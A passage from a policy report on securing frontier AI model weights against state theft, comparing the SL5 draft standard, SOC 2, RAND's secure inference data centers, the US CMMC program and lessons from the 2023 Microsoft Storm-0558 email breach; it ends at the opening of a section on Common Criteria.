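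The limit also has to apply to every route by which weights could leave, because a limit on the main connection would achieve little if a maintenance line bypassed it. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* lists three kinds of route: the main network, the separate networks that staff use to manage equipment, and covert channels. Under the draft, transfers too large for the limit travel on encrypted physical media, so staff will sometimes have a good reason to carry 2 TB out of the room. The company then depends on encryption and on its custodians to keep those drives safe.

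Smaller secrets pass through easily. A two-page description of a new training method might be 6 kB, which would take a tenth of a second to send at the illustrative rate.

### The same check under SOC 2

The closest trust services criterion is CC6.7, which covers moving and removing information. A company could meet it with the limiting hardware, or with encrypted connections, blocked USB ports and software that looks for suspicious transfers.

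An assessor applying the SL5 draft could go further without relying on a promise from management. She could trace every cable leaving the enclave, confirm that each passes through the hardware that limits the data rate, then send data as fast as possible and measure how fast it arrives. She could also take control of a machine inside the enclave and try to raise the limit from there. Dividing the size of the model by the measured rate would give the shortest time in which a thief could copy it by that route.

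| | CC6.7 | The SL5 draft | The SL5 draft plus a maximum rate set by an outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must have | Suitable measures of its own choice | Hardware that limits the outbound rate of each enclave | The same hardware |
| What the assessor can establish | Whether the chosen measures suit the company's commitments | The highest possible rate and the shortest copying time | The same |
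| Clear grounds for failing the company | The measures fall short of those commitments | The hardware is missing, or software can override it | Also, the measured rate is above the maximum |

The measurement makes the draft much more informative than CC6.7 for someone worried about a state attacker, but it doesn't settle whether the result is good enough. Suppose the assessor finds that the hardware works perfectly and lets out 10 megabytes per second. At that rate, the whole 2 TB model could leave in a little over two days. The assessor might think this absurd, but the company could reply that its security team would notice a theft within hours and that it considers two days acceptable. The draft sets no numerical limit that the assessor could use to reject that reply.

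Unlike SOC 2, NIST's underlying control also requires exfiltration tests, in which testers try to get information out. But the draft leaves their frequency blank too, and the control doesn't specify who the testers should be, so a company could have two of its own engineers test the enclave every five years.

A SOC 2 auditor could make the same measurement if the company had chosen to promise a particular rate, but the draft requires anyone who claims to follow it to use the hardware.

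### What the company still decides

Thirty-six of the draft's 43 controls contain at least one blank. Thiergart and colleagues fill in one or more blanks in 19 of these and none in the other 17, although their guidance narrows the choice for some of the 17. They mostly specify where a control applies and what it consists of, such as interlocking doors at every Red Zone entrance, and less often how much is enough. Ten of the 43 controls, nearly all about suppliers and hardware development, largely refer the company to another NIST publication.

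The company's most important choice, made before any controls apply, is which models to designate for SL5 protection. It decides this using its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A developer that set its thresholds high could follow the whole standard for one research model and keep a slightly weaker model on an ordinary cloud service. Developers have a commercial reason to set high thresholds, because a designated model has to stay on a network that customers can't reach.

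The company also approves its own buildings. Government rules for intelligence facilities call for an accrediting official, and the draft gives that role to the company's chief security officer or site security manager. Even an honest security chief may find it hard to reject a $500 million building that the company needs by the spring. In this respect the draft is weaker than SOC 2, where an outside accountant signs the opinion. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification provides any meaningful assurance.

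Version 0.1 omits many controls. It leaves incident response and software updates for later because neither takes years to arrange, so a company that met every requirement in the draft could still respond poorly to incidents or update its software slowly. The complete standard will build on the controls that the US Defense Department requires for cloud systems holding secret information, and future versions will explain how the two fit together.

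Other gaps exist because nobody has a solution. The company must hold outside data in an isolated area while screening it for material designed to corrupt or manipulate its models, but Thiergart and colleagues say the best available detection is inadequate against sophisticated attackers. They also don't know whether two encryption devices can protect a long-distance link from an OC5 attacker. They list the right bandwidth limit as an open question too, so a later version may include the missing number.

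Leaving these matters open is reasonable in a first draft, and a wrong number might be worse than none. A limit of 63 kB per second could be needlessly strict for a model ten times as large and far too loose for a small one. The draft could avoid this by setting a minimum copying time instead of a rate. It could require that even a compressed copy take at least two years, counting all enclaves together. Each company would calculate its own rate, and an assessor could check the arithmetic. It would be hard to agree on the minimum time and on how far a thief could compress the weights.

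### RAND's data centers for finished models

In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed a narrower solution, SL5 facilities that would only run trained models (inference), with no training or research on site. The design strictly divides the system into separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that let data flow in only one direction. A thief can't send weights out through a diode that lets questions in, but the answers also have to leave, so the outgoing path needs its own protection.

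For the most important components, RAND recommends formal methods, which means proving mathematically that a design does what its specification requires. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases someone tries, a proof can cover every case the specification describes. But a proof holds only if its assumptions do, so a proof about a chip's design doesn't apply if a factory secretly changes the chip. RAND's approach extends from the first concept down to the circuits and keeps features to a minimum, partly because small, simple devices are easier to prove correct.

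RAND says companies or governments could build these centers today with proven technology. This is compatible with its 2024 judgment that SL5 was out of reach, if that judgment was about a frontier developer's whole operation and the new one is about a single-purpose building. The centers would have fixed software, few connections and strict limits on who can enter. RAND accepts that these constraints make them unsuitable for general use and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It asks for detailed designs and prototypes as the next step, so nobody has yet shown that such a center can withstand a real attack.

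The diodes would not help if a state copied the weights from the developer's research network before they reached the secure center. RAND's design and the task force's draft therefore solve different parts of the problem, and a developer might want both.

### What it would cost researchers

The draft would slow down some research considerably. Researchers cannot write and run code interactively in a weight enclave, because all code must first pass testing and be signed. This would be especially hard on people who study a model's inner workings, because they often try something small, look at the result and immediately try something else. If approval took two hours, a researcher could get through four steps in an eight-hour day. She could submit many variations at once, but she couldn't use the result of one to design the next.

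The draft might make it impossible to train a model across several data centers. Machines in a training run normally exchange updates constantly over fast connections, but under the draft, large transfers between enclaves would move on physical drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could train separately and combine their results once a day by courier, though they don't claim this would work.

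The rules on presence could also be expensive. Researchers can use the network only in a Red Zone, where anyone without the highest clearance needs a fully cleared escort. If a company had 300 researchers on the network and had cleared 50 of them to that level, the other 250 would need escorts all day, which is five uncleared researchers for each cleared one. The company could clear more people, but then more people could enter the rooms unescorted.

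Thiergart and colleagues reply that they designed the standard with speed and competition in mind. Most experiments would run outside the enclaves, on the wider SL5 network, where researchers and AI models can try out code that has not passed the full human review, provided it runs in confined environments with limited privileges. The strictest rules apply only to work that needs direct access to the weights. This arrangement may be tolerable for a company whose AI models do most of the research, since the models can work in isolation and prepare the next hundred experiments while the first awaits approval.

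For now, the draft asks a company only to make the slow preparations that would let it adopt these restrictions later. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* makes a similar case for a national program that would develop the hardware, software, facilities and personnel security in advance, so that the United States has the option if it becomes strategically important. Preparing early is sensible, because a company couldn't put up a shielded building quickly enough in a crisis. But somebody has to pay for the buildings and vet the staff years before knowing whether the company will use them. The company may also hesitate to switch in the middle of a close race, when secure weights would be most valuable.

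Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate how much the standard would slow research. They ask AI companies for evidence and say it could change the requirements. A company could start by having one research team work under the enclave rules for three months and comparing its progress with a similar team's outside the enclave.

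## US defense contractors: required controls and government assessors

Under the SL5 draft, a company's own security chief would approve its buildings. The US Defense Department trusted its contractors in much the same way for years before deciding that it needed outside assessors. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program prescribes the controls a contractor must have, and at the program's top level, government staff check them. The department suspended the outside assessments in July 2026, before most of them had become compulsory.

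### Thefts and self-reported scores

Defense contractors hold a lot of sensitive but unclassified material, such as technical drawings and specifications, which the government calls controlled unclassified information (CUI). Contractors that handle CUI have to meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, a shorter standard related to the SP 800-53 catalog. In the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the final rule that created the program, the Department of Defense acknowledged that it had until then relied on bidders' own statements that they met the requirements.

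The *Washington Post* reported in June 2018 that hackers working for the Chinese government had stolen 614 gigabytes of data from a Navy contractor early that year. A model with 300 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up about as much space as that data. The stolen files, which the contractor had kept on an unclassified network, included plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile. In 2019, the Defense Department's inspector general reported that contractors did not consistently apply the required controls, including basic ones such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication.

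A later case shows how wrong a self-assessment can be. In 2021, the contractor MORSECORP scored itself 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. The next year, an outside consultant told the company its score was −142, according to the US Justice Department, which announced a $4.6 million settlement with MORSECORP in 2025.

A competent outsider could have found most of these problems without knowing anything about foreign intelligence services. CMMC was mainly a way to make contractors do what their contracts already required.

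### The levels and the pause

eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the current text of the rule, gives the number of requirements in each of the program's three levels.

| Level | Requirements | Assessor under the full program | What new contracts may require during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | The contractor | Self-assessment every year |
| 2 | 110 | The contractor or an accredited private firm, depending on the contract | Self-assessment every three years |
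| 3 | The same 110, plus 24 | A private firm for the 110, then government staff for the 24 | No Level 3 assessment |

The department's program managers choose the level for each contract, whereas under the SL5 draft the company decides which models need protection. A company that wants Level 3 must first meet every Level 2 requirement in an assessment by a private firm, as McDermott's *CMMC Level 3* (2024) explains. Staff of the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, part of the agency that manages defense contracts, then assess the 24 requirements that Level 3 adds.

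The department planned to introduce these requirements in four yearly phases. Phase 1, which covers mainly self-assessments, began on November 10, 2025. Phase 2 would have made private assessments a normal condition of contracts involving CUI from November 10, 2026, and Phase 3 would have done the same for Level 3 assessments a year later. On July 13, 2026, the department suspended Phase 2 and the later phases. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* says that officials may no longer require either kind of outside assessment and must amend solicitations that already do. The pause was still in force when a House subcommittee held a hearing about it on November 18, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

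The 110 requirements still apply. The Department of War's *About CMMC* says the department will enforce them through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments". The 24 additional requirements are still in the rule, but for now contractors don't have to pass a CMMC assessment covering them.

### Requirements for an attacker who keeps trying

Those 24 come from NIST SP 800-172, a supplement NIST wrote to address the "advanced persistent threat". The rule defines this as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources who may combine hacking with physical methods and deception. The adversary tries repeatedly over a long period and adapts when defenders resist. No trust services criterion describes an attacker in this much detail.

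The definition fits a state's hackers well, but it also fits a skilled criminal gang because it doesn't specify a budget, staff size or time limit. RAND's OC3 attackers with $1 million and its OC5 attackers with $1 billion could both qualify, so a reader can't tell from the definition which of them the requirements are supposed to stop.

SP 800-172 starts from the assumption that such an attacker will sometimes get in. Its requirements therefore follow three strategies:

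- a penetration-resistant architecture, which makes it hard to enter and move around
- damage-limiting operations, which help defenders notice intruders and restrict what they can do
- designing for resiliency and survivability, so that the system keeps working under attack and recovers afterward

For model weights, the first two strategies matter most, because recovery can't undo a theft.

The 2021 edition also links each requirement to its intended effects on the attacker, in five broad categories: redirect, preclude, impede, limit and expose. For example, a decoy server might redirect an attacker to worthless data, while a search for hidden intruders might expose one. This is useful because whoever writes a control has to explain how it affects the attacker. A company that classified METR's 65 or so controls this way might find that few of them would expose an intruder already inside.

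But the effects are not quantified. A measure can "impede" an attacker whether it delays her by an afternoon or a year.

### Blanks that the government fills in

Like the catalog behind the SL5 draft, SP 800-172 has blanks for organization-defined parameters. NIST leaves the agency that owns the information to choose requirements and fill in the blanks. The rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, assigns values for Level 3 wherever they apply. Here are four of those values.

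| What the contractor must have | Blank in NIST's text | The department's value |
|---|---|---|
| A security operations center | Hours of operation | Around the clock, though staff may be remote or on call |
| An incident response team | Time to deploy | Within 24 hours |
| Penetration tests | Frequency | At least annually, or when security changes significantly |
| Training about sophisticated attackers | Frequency | On hiring, after a significant cyber event, and at least annually |

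A government assessor can fail a contractor whose response team needs three days to assemble, whereas a SOC 2 auditor would first have to discuss whether three days suits the company's objectives. The fixed values also let the department compare contractors, since a "24-hour" team means the same thing at each one.

All four values measure what the defender does, and none of them measures how strong an attack the defender can stop. The penetration tests are the clearest example. The department fixed how often they happen but not how long the testers work, how much they can spend or how good they must be. The requirement is to conduct the tests, so a contractor could meet it in a year when the testers got in. (Other requirements oblige the contractor to deal with the weaknesses it finds.)

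The department also chose only 24 of the 35 requirements in the 2021 edition. It left out two-person approval for critical operations, enhanced staff screening, and diverse system components, all of which the SL5 draft includes in some form. It may have thought, perhaps correctly, that these were too expensive for a company that makes aircraft parts. But for a company holding frontier weights, a government list could be weaker than the one a worried security chief would write.

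Each of the 24 Level 3 requirements is worth one point, whereas Level 2 requirements are worth one, three or five, depending on their importance. A contractor that scores at least 20 at Level 3 can receive a conditional status and has 180 days to meet the rest. It must already meet seven of the requirements, including the operations center, the response team and the supply chain plan. Penetration testing isn't among the seven, so a contractor could hold a conditional Level 3 status for almost six months without having done any.

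### One requirement, from text to score

Requirement AC.L3-3.1.2e, as quoted by McDermott, allows "only those information resources that are owned, provisioned or issued by the organization" to access the contractor's systems, so an employee can't connect from her home computer.

To assess this requirement under NIST's assessment guide, SP 800-172A, an assessor determines whether the contractor has identified the resources that it owns, provides or issues, and whether it restricts access to those resources. The assessor can examine documents, interview staff or test the mechanism, but doesn't have to do all three.

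Suppose a contractor keeps a list of its 2,000 laptops. The assessor tries to connect with a laptop that isn't on the list, and the network blocks it. She then finds an old mail server, also holding CUI, that lets any computer connect with a valid password. The contractor has identified its laptops but doesn't limit access to those laptops on every system. The rule requires it to meet every applicable objective, so it fails the whole requirement and scores 23 if it meets all the others. It can have a conditional status while it fixes the mail server, and it gets the full status if it does so within 180 days.

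A contractor that passes has closed a real gap, because an attacker with a stolen password would also need one of the contractor's computers.

A state could infect an employee's laptop, steal it, or tamper with it before delivery, and the network would still recognize it as contractor-issued. Passing the requirement shows that one identifiable route is harder, but the assessor has no procedure for finding out how much harder it is for 100 professionals with a year to work. The same is true of the other 133 findings in a full Level 3 assessment. A contractor that passes them all is probably much better protected than an average technology company, but the assessors will not have estimated the odds of an OC4 operation succeeding.

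### Does the program improve security?

There is little direct evidence on whether CMMC improves security. In 2021, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that the Department of Defense had no measures of CMMC's results, such as a reduction in the risk to sensitive information. In January 2025, the department's inspector general found that the department had not properly carried out its process for authorizing private assessment firms, which raised the risk of unqualified firms doing the work. Neither finding shows that CMMC fails to improve security, but the audits do show that the department set up the program before it had a good way to check it.

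The program seems to change what contractors do. Redspin, a company that sells CMMC assessments, surveyed defense contractors in 2026. Despite the pause, most respondents already had Level 2 certification or were still working toward it. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that their security spending had largely stayed the same. Redspin has an interest in this result, and contractors who answer a CMMC survey probably care more about CMMC than most. Some may also be preparing for the requirement to return.

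Contractors must report cyber incidents within 72 hours, so the department could use data it already collects to compare companies that passed an outside assessment with similar companies that only assessed themselves. The comparison would need care, because a company with better monitoring discovers more break-ins and may therefore look less secure.

### Cost, scope and old editions

The department complained of prohibitive costs and a severe shortage of assessors when it suspended Phase 2. MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms* reported that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said these problems were forcing small companies and new entrants out of defense work. The US Small Business Administration put the cost at close to $600,000 for some companies, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*.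 At the November hearing, the head of a five-person company said he had been quoted just under $200,000, or almost $40,000 per person, to prepare for Level 2, make repairs and pay an assessor.

Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, reported that there were about 100 third-party assessors and that experts thought the program needed thousands. The shortage is easy to believe, because if 50,000 contractors (an invented but plausible number) each needed an assessment every three years, 100 firms would each have to complete about 167 per year.

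The cost argument for the pause is weaker than it looks. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* describes a news investigation into the department's summaries of 997 responses from industry and others. Respondents often complained about the costs of software licenses, specialized systems and documentation. Many of these costs come from the controls, which contractors have had to implement for years, rather than from the assessment. The pause therefore saves an honest contractor with good controls only the assessor's fee and some paperwork, while a contractor that never implemented the controls saves much more. However, more than half of the respondents supported the pause, according to Davies in SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

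Davies also wants the program to depend less on point-in-time assessments. This criticism is fair for state attackers, since a status lasts three years and an OC4 operation takes about one. But during the pause contractors rely on self-assessments, which are also point-in-time and lack an independent assessor. Security experts quoted in MeriTalk's *CMMC Pause Divides Cyber Experts on Compliance Future* disagreed about whether the department should adjust certification or measure security outcomes instead. Measuring outcomes would be very hard for theft by states, because the most important outcome is the theft itself, which the attacker tries to hide.

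Small contractors also complain about how much they must secure. Officials and larger companies mark information as CUI inconsistently, so a supplier may have to secure a whole package of drawings when only a few need protection. Witnesses at the hearing asked for clearer marking and for shared online environments where suppliers could view sensitive files without storing them. The head of the five-person company opposed weakening the requirements because the threat is real.

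Slow revision is a more general problem for prescriptive regimes. FutureFeed's *NIST 800-172 and CMMC Level 3* reports that NIST finalized a new edition of SP 800-172 on May 13, 2026, and withdrew the 2021 edition. The CMMC rule still requires the 2021 edition and will until the department formally amends it, which takes time. The department proposed the CMMC program in December 2023 and began putting it into contracts in November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), though it suspended the next phase in a day.

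A fixed edition does let contractors know what an assessor will check. Flexible criteria can also go unrevised for years, as the AICPA's have since 2017. A department task force has since outlined possible reforms, including clearer guidance for assessors, a move to the newer edition of SP 800-171, and a narrower restart of Phase 2. The department had approved none of them by the end of October.

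### Congress adds AI

A frontier developer's weights would mostly fall outside CMMC as it stands. The program protects information that the government, or a company acting on its behalf, creates or possesses. A model that a developer trained with its own money for its own customers would not normally qualify, although a version trained on the department's CUI might. CMMC also exempts contracts exclusively for commercial off-the-shelf products. Even a developer that handled CUI could keep it on a small isolated system and have only that system assessed, leaving out its research cluster.

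Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, enacted on December 18, 2025, directs the department to develop a broader framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it acquires. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the department must then incorporate the framework into its procurement rules and into CMMC, so that it binds contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. This could bring model weights into CMMC.

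The framework must address theft. ARI, an advocacy group that pushed for the provision, says the framework will cover theft of systems and data, tampering, supply chains and risks from staff, and expects it to provide baseline protection against model theft. That presumably includes theft by states. How capable an attacker contractors must be able to stop depends on the requirements the department writes. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, says the department must tailor the requirements by weighing costs against benefits. The department could require SL4 for the most capable models, or it could add a few lines about AI to the existing 110 requirements.

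Lawfare describes the purpose of section 1513 as reducing risks to the department from its own adoption of AI. This is narrower than reducing the risks to everyone. If a state copied a model and used it against foreign companies, the department's own copy would still work.

The neighboring section 1512 orders a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days, or by mid-June 2026, and a report by August 31, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The department does not appear to have published the policy, the report or the section 1513 framework. It has also suspended the outside assessments that would have been the most obvious way to enforce the framework. If it added requirements for protecting weights to CMMC, it would have to lift or amend that suspension before it could send anyone to check them.

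Some members of Congress want to be told about thefts of model weights. A Senate bill on GovInfo would count the theft or exfiltration of model weights as a "covered incident" for companies that supply frontier models to the department. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a subcommittee's draft for the next authorization act, includes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A developer can only report a theft it has noticed, so monitoring like that required at Level 3 would make either proposal more useful.

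## The 2023 Microsoft email breach and the limits of control lists

Cloud companies that sell to US federal agencies also have to meet controls from a government list, NIST SP 800-53. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), an accredited outside firm assesses a cloud service against these controls, and agency officials decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Microsoft's government email service has had a FedRAMP authorization since 2014, but in 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of senior US officials.

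The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of federal officials and private security experts that studied major incidents for the Department of Homeland Security. The Board concluded that the breach was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

### How one key opened government mailboxes

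When someone logs in to a cloud service, an identity system issues a small piece of data, called a token, that identifies them. It signs the token with a secret signing key, and the mail service checks the signature before opening the mailbox. Anyone who copies the key can sign tokens and pose as any user it covers. Strong passwords and multifactor authentication don't help, because the attacker never has to log in.

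The hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts such as Hotmail. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But it still replaced consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them after a major outage linked to that process that year. It had no system to alert staff when a key got too old, so the key still worked in 2023.

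Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how a stolen key meant only for consumer accounts could open government email. In 2018, Microsoft began publishing the information for checking consumer and business signatures in one place. Its software library checked whether a signature was genuine, but not whether the key was allowed to sign for that kind of account. The mail system's developers assumed the library checked both, so the stolen key could open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

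Storm-0558 was reading mail by mid-May 2023 and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The Board counts 22 affected organizations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included the commerce secretary, the ambassador to China and a member of Congress. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. US officials said none of the breached systems were classified, according to Fortune (2023).

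### The customer that noticed

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the breach. Its security team saw unusual activity on June 15, and the next day a rule the team had written, known as Big Yellow Taxi, raised several alerts. The rule searched a detailed log of mailbox access for applications behaving unusually. It had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have been mistaken for normal use, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

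The State Department could see the log only because it paid for a premium license, which few if any other victims had. On June 23, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the department was also a victim and switched on the detailed log there, but the log could not show what the hackers had already done.

Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices. It took ten days to discover that the hackers were using tokens signed with Microsoft's own key. After Microsoft invalidated the key, it saw Storm-0558 try to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing.

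### What nobody knows about the theft

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the hackers got the key, including an insider and a quantum computer that could break its encryption. In September 2023, it said the most likely source was a crash dump, a file recording a computer's memory when a program failed. According to this theory, the key ended up in a crash dump in 2021, staff moved the file to the corporate network, and Storm-0558 found it using an engineer's account.

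Microsoft corrected this account in March 2024, saying it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It still thought that mistakes by its staff had probably let the key out, but it had no logs showing the theft because it had not kept them long enough. The Board criticized the company for leaving the error uncorrected for months, because customers might have believed Microsoft had found and fixed the cause. The Board also could not rule out that the hackers had taken other keys.

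Storm-0558 broke into Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. Microsoft believes the group had earlier infected the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020, and that the engineer later connected the device to the network. Microsoft thinks the 2021 intrusion and the 2023 email breach are probably related but has no direct evidence. If Storm-0558 took the key in 2021, it had the key for about two years before anyone noticed.

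### What the authorization covered

The Board doesn't specify which of Microsoft's government clouds the State Department used. It was most likely the Government Community Cloud (GCC), which has been certified at the Moderate level since November 20, 2014, according to FedRAMP's *Microsoft 365 Government Community Cloud & Supporting Services*. ExecutiveBiz's *Microsoft Obtains FedRAMP Authorization to Deploy Office 365 at HHS* reports that an outside firm did the original assessment against the Moderate requirements. FedRAMP had not finished reviewing GCC High, Microsoft's stricter version, when Wakeman (2024) described its status for Microsoft in *Support for FedRAMP in Microsoft 365 Government (GCC High)*.

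In GCC High, the Office 365 authorization covers Exchange Online, and a separate authorization for Azure, Microsoft's general cloud platform, covers the identity system for organizations. Neither of Wakeman's lists for these authorizations includes the consumer account system, although the Azure list is not exhaustive. If GCC is divided the same way, a FedRAMP assessor probably had no reason to examine the system that used the stolen key.

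Four controls on NIST's moderate list concern the failures in the breach. SC-12 requires an organization to manage its cryptographic keys, but leaves the requirements for creating, storing and destroying them blank. AU-2 covers which events to log, AU-6 covers reviewing the logs, and SI-4 covers monitoring for attacks. The Board nevertheless found that the government's requirements "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance".

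### Missing, vague, broken or out of scope

The failures had different causes, and a longer list of controls would have fixed only some of them. The classifications below are approximate because the assessors' working papers are not public.

| What went wrong | Problem with the control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A key from 2016 still worked in 2023 | Probably out of scope, and vague in any case | The key belonged to the consumer system, and SC-12 itself sets no maximum age |
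| Exchange Online accepted a consumer key for government accounts | Present but broken | The service was supposed to admit only authorized users, but a coding mistake let others in |
| Microsoft accepted tokens that it had never issued | Missing | The requirements did not consistently cover how a provider issues tokens |
| Most victims could not see the detailed access log | Vague | AU-2 requires logging, but Microsoft could charge customers extra for this log |
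| Microsoft did not notice the forged tokens | Vague | SI-4 requires monitoring but doesn't specify a check for forged tokens |
| An infected device joined the corporate network | Probably out of scope | The corporate network is separate from the government cloud |

Microsoft failed to follow its own plan to retire the key, but the Board did not identify a FedRAMP requirement that Microsoft broke. Wyden (2023), a US senator writing before the review began, argued that federal guidelines called for replacing keys more often and that the outside audits required for FedRAMP should have caught such obvious flaws. He asked the Board to find out why they hadn't. The Board faulted the requirements but did not explain what the auditors had examined.

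The failures of scope are the hardest to fix by improving the control list. The validation flaw let anyone who stole a consumer key read government mail, so the security of that mail also depended on the consumer system. An assessor who examined only the government cloud could have found every control there working properly. Microsoft's federal business did earn a perfect score of 110 in a voluntary assessment against the CMMC Level 2 requirements, according to Wakeman.

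Ordinary penetration testers would probably have missed the flaw too. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tried to recreate the attack afterward, but it could not forge a token because it didn't have the key. Microsoft could have found the flaw in advance by signing a test token with a consumer key and checking whether it opened a business mailbox. This test would have been easy, but someone would have had to suspect the flaw first.

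### A signing key compared with model weights

A thief can steal a signing key or a file of model weights just by copying it, so the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. The two differ greatly in size and in how a thief uses them.

| | Signing key | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size | A few kilobytes | Terabytes |
| Time to copy at 63 kB per second | Less than a second | About a year for 2 TB |
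| Where the thief uses the copy | On the owner's systems | On the thief's own computers |
| What the owner can do after discovering the theft | Invalidate the key | Nothing that disables the copy |

Model weights are far larger than a signing key, which helps the developer because the SL5 draft's limit on outgoing data could delay their theft for months. The same limit would be useless against the theft of a key. However, a company can keep a key inside a hardware security module, a device that signs tokens without releasing the key, although the Board accepts that this may not be practical at every scale. Weights are harder to confine this way because a large model has to run on many chips at once.

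The use of stolen model weights would be harder to detect than the email breach was. The State Department caught Storm-0558 because the hackers had to read the mail through Microsoft's service, which left traces in a log. A state running a stolen model in its own data center would leave no such traces with the developer.

A stolen signing key could also be used to steal model weights. If a developer's weight store relies on tokens to identify staff, a thief with the right key could forge tokens and pose as an engineer who has access. The thief could also forge both approvals for an export that needs two people, unless the approvals depend on something besides the tokens. A developer that rents its servers should therefore ask how its cloud provider protects signing keys, as well as how it guards the building.

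### Was the list meant to stop a state?

The breach is good evidence against relying on a control list alone. The government specified the controls and an outside firm assessed them, but the hackers used weaknesses that the controls didn't address. Some of Microsoft's competitors had better protection even though FedRAMP didn't require it. The Board reports that Google rebuilt its identity system after Chinese hackers broke into the company in 2009. Google now records many of the tokens it issues, so it can recognize a forged one, and replaces keys automatically where possible. Amazon's system signs each request so that the signature authorizes only that request. Oracle gives each customer a separate key pair.

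The Board attributes these improvements to the companies' understanding of the threat. Google's investigators have linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the 2009 attack, so this kind of attacker was well known. The competitors' record supports letting companies choose their own methods, since the three solutions differ and are all better than what Microsoft had. But Microsoft had the same freedom and knew about the same attacks, and it still did not give its old consumer system enough priority, which the list did not require it to do.

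A supporter of prescriptive regimes could reply that nobody designed this list to stop a high-priority state operation. FedRAMP's Moderate level, like NIST's impact levels, does not specify an attacker. Storm-0558 was a capable attacker. The FBI and CISA considered its campaign highly sophisticated, and the group read the mailboxes of officials preparing the secretary of state's trip to Beijing, among others. OC4 is a reasonable guess for the group's place on RAND's scale, but its budget and staff size are unknown.

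This reply is fair, but it doesn't justify the gap in the list. Stopping this attack did not require extraordinary defenses. If Microsoft had replaced its keys every month, as the Board suggests, a key from 2021 would have been useless in 2023, and the hackers would have had to steal at least two keys for six weeks of access. They might still have succeeded. But FedRAMP could have required a maximum age for keys without modeling a foreign intelligence service.

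The Board recommended that NIST add protections for cloud identity systems to its catalog, and that the bodies that write identity standards plan for advanced state attackers. It also recommended tailoring controls more flexibly, so that providers could concentrate on critical components such as identity systems.

One breach can't show how many attacks FedRAMP's controls have stopped, and nobody publishes a count of failed break-ins. Agencies might also have chosen less secure providers without the program.

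### Changes since the breach

Microsoft replaced other signing keys and began issuing new ones from infrastructure it considered safer. It updated its libraries to check automatically whether a key may sign for a given kind of account. Microsoft also says that its debugging process now prohibits moving crash dumps out of the production environment. In November 2023, it announced a wider program, the Secure Future Initiative. Joyce, who sat on the Board for the National Security Agency, wrote that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its basic security (Joyce, 2024, in *Cyber Safety Review Board*).

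In January 2024, however, Microsoft disclosed that another group, which the US government has linked to Russian foreign intelligence, had broken into its corporate email. The group also gained access to some of Microsoft's source code. The Board considered this a sign that Microsoft had not yet made the necessary changes.

The Board recommended that FedRAMP regularly review old authorizations, specially review services after serious incidents, and strengthen its logging requirements, with the logs free to customers. Microsoft is now seeking a stricter authorization for GCC, and FedRAMP lists GCC as in process at the High level.

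A ProPublica investigation in 2026 raised doubts about how well FedRAMP can enforce its requirements. According to the findings quoted in Slashdot's *Federal Cyber Experts Called Microsoft's Cloud 'a Pile of Shit'*, federal reviewers complained in late 2024 that Microsoft had not provided proper security documentation for GCC High, which left them with a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". They approved it anyway because agencies already depended on it. The approval included what ProPublica described as a kind of "buyer beware" notice to agencies (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *On Microsoft’s Lousy Cloud Security*).

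Microsoft defends the authorization, pointing out that an accredited firm had independently verified its controls and that providers must keep reporting on their security afterward. ProPublica's findings, as quoted, concern documentation, so they don't establish whether a state could steal another signing key. But they show how hard it is for the government to refuse a supplier it already relies on, and a frontier developer whose model was used across federal agencies could benefit from the same reluctance.

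## Common Criteria: measuring the effort an attack would take

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smartcards, security chips and office printers. FedRAMP's assessors check whether a cloud provider has the required controls, while Common Criteria specialists also attack the product and score how much effort a successful attack takes. A sponsor, usually the manufacturer, hires a laboratory to evaluate the product, and a certification body such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) issues the certificate.

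### How evaluators search and attack

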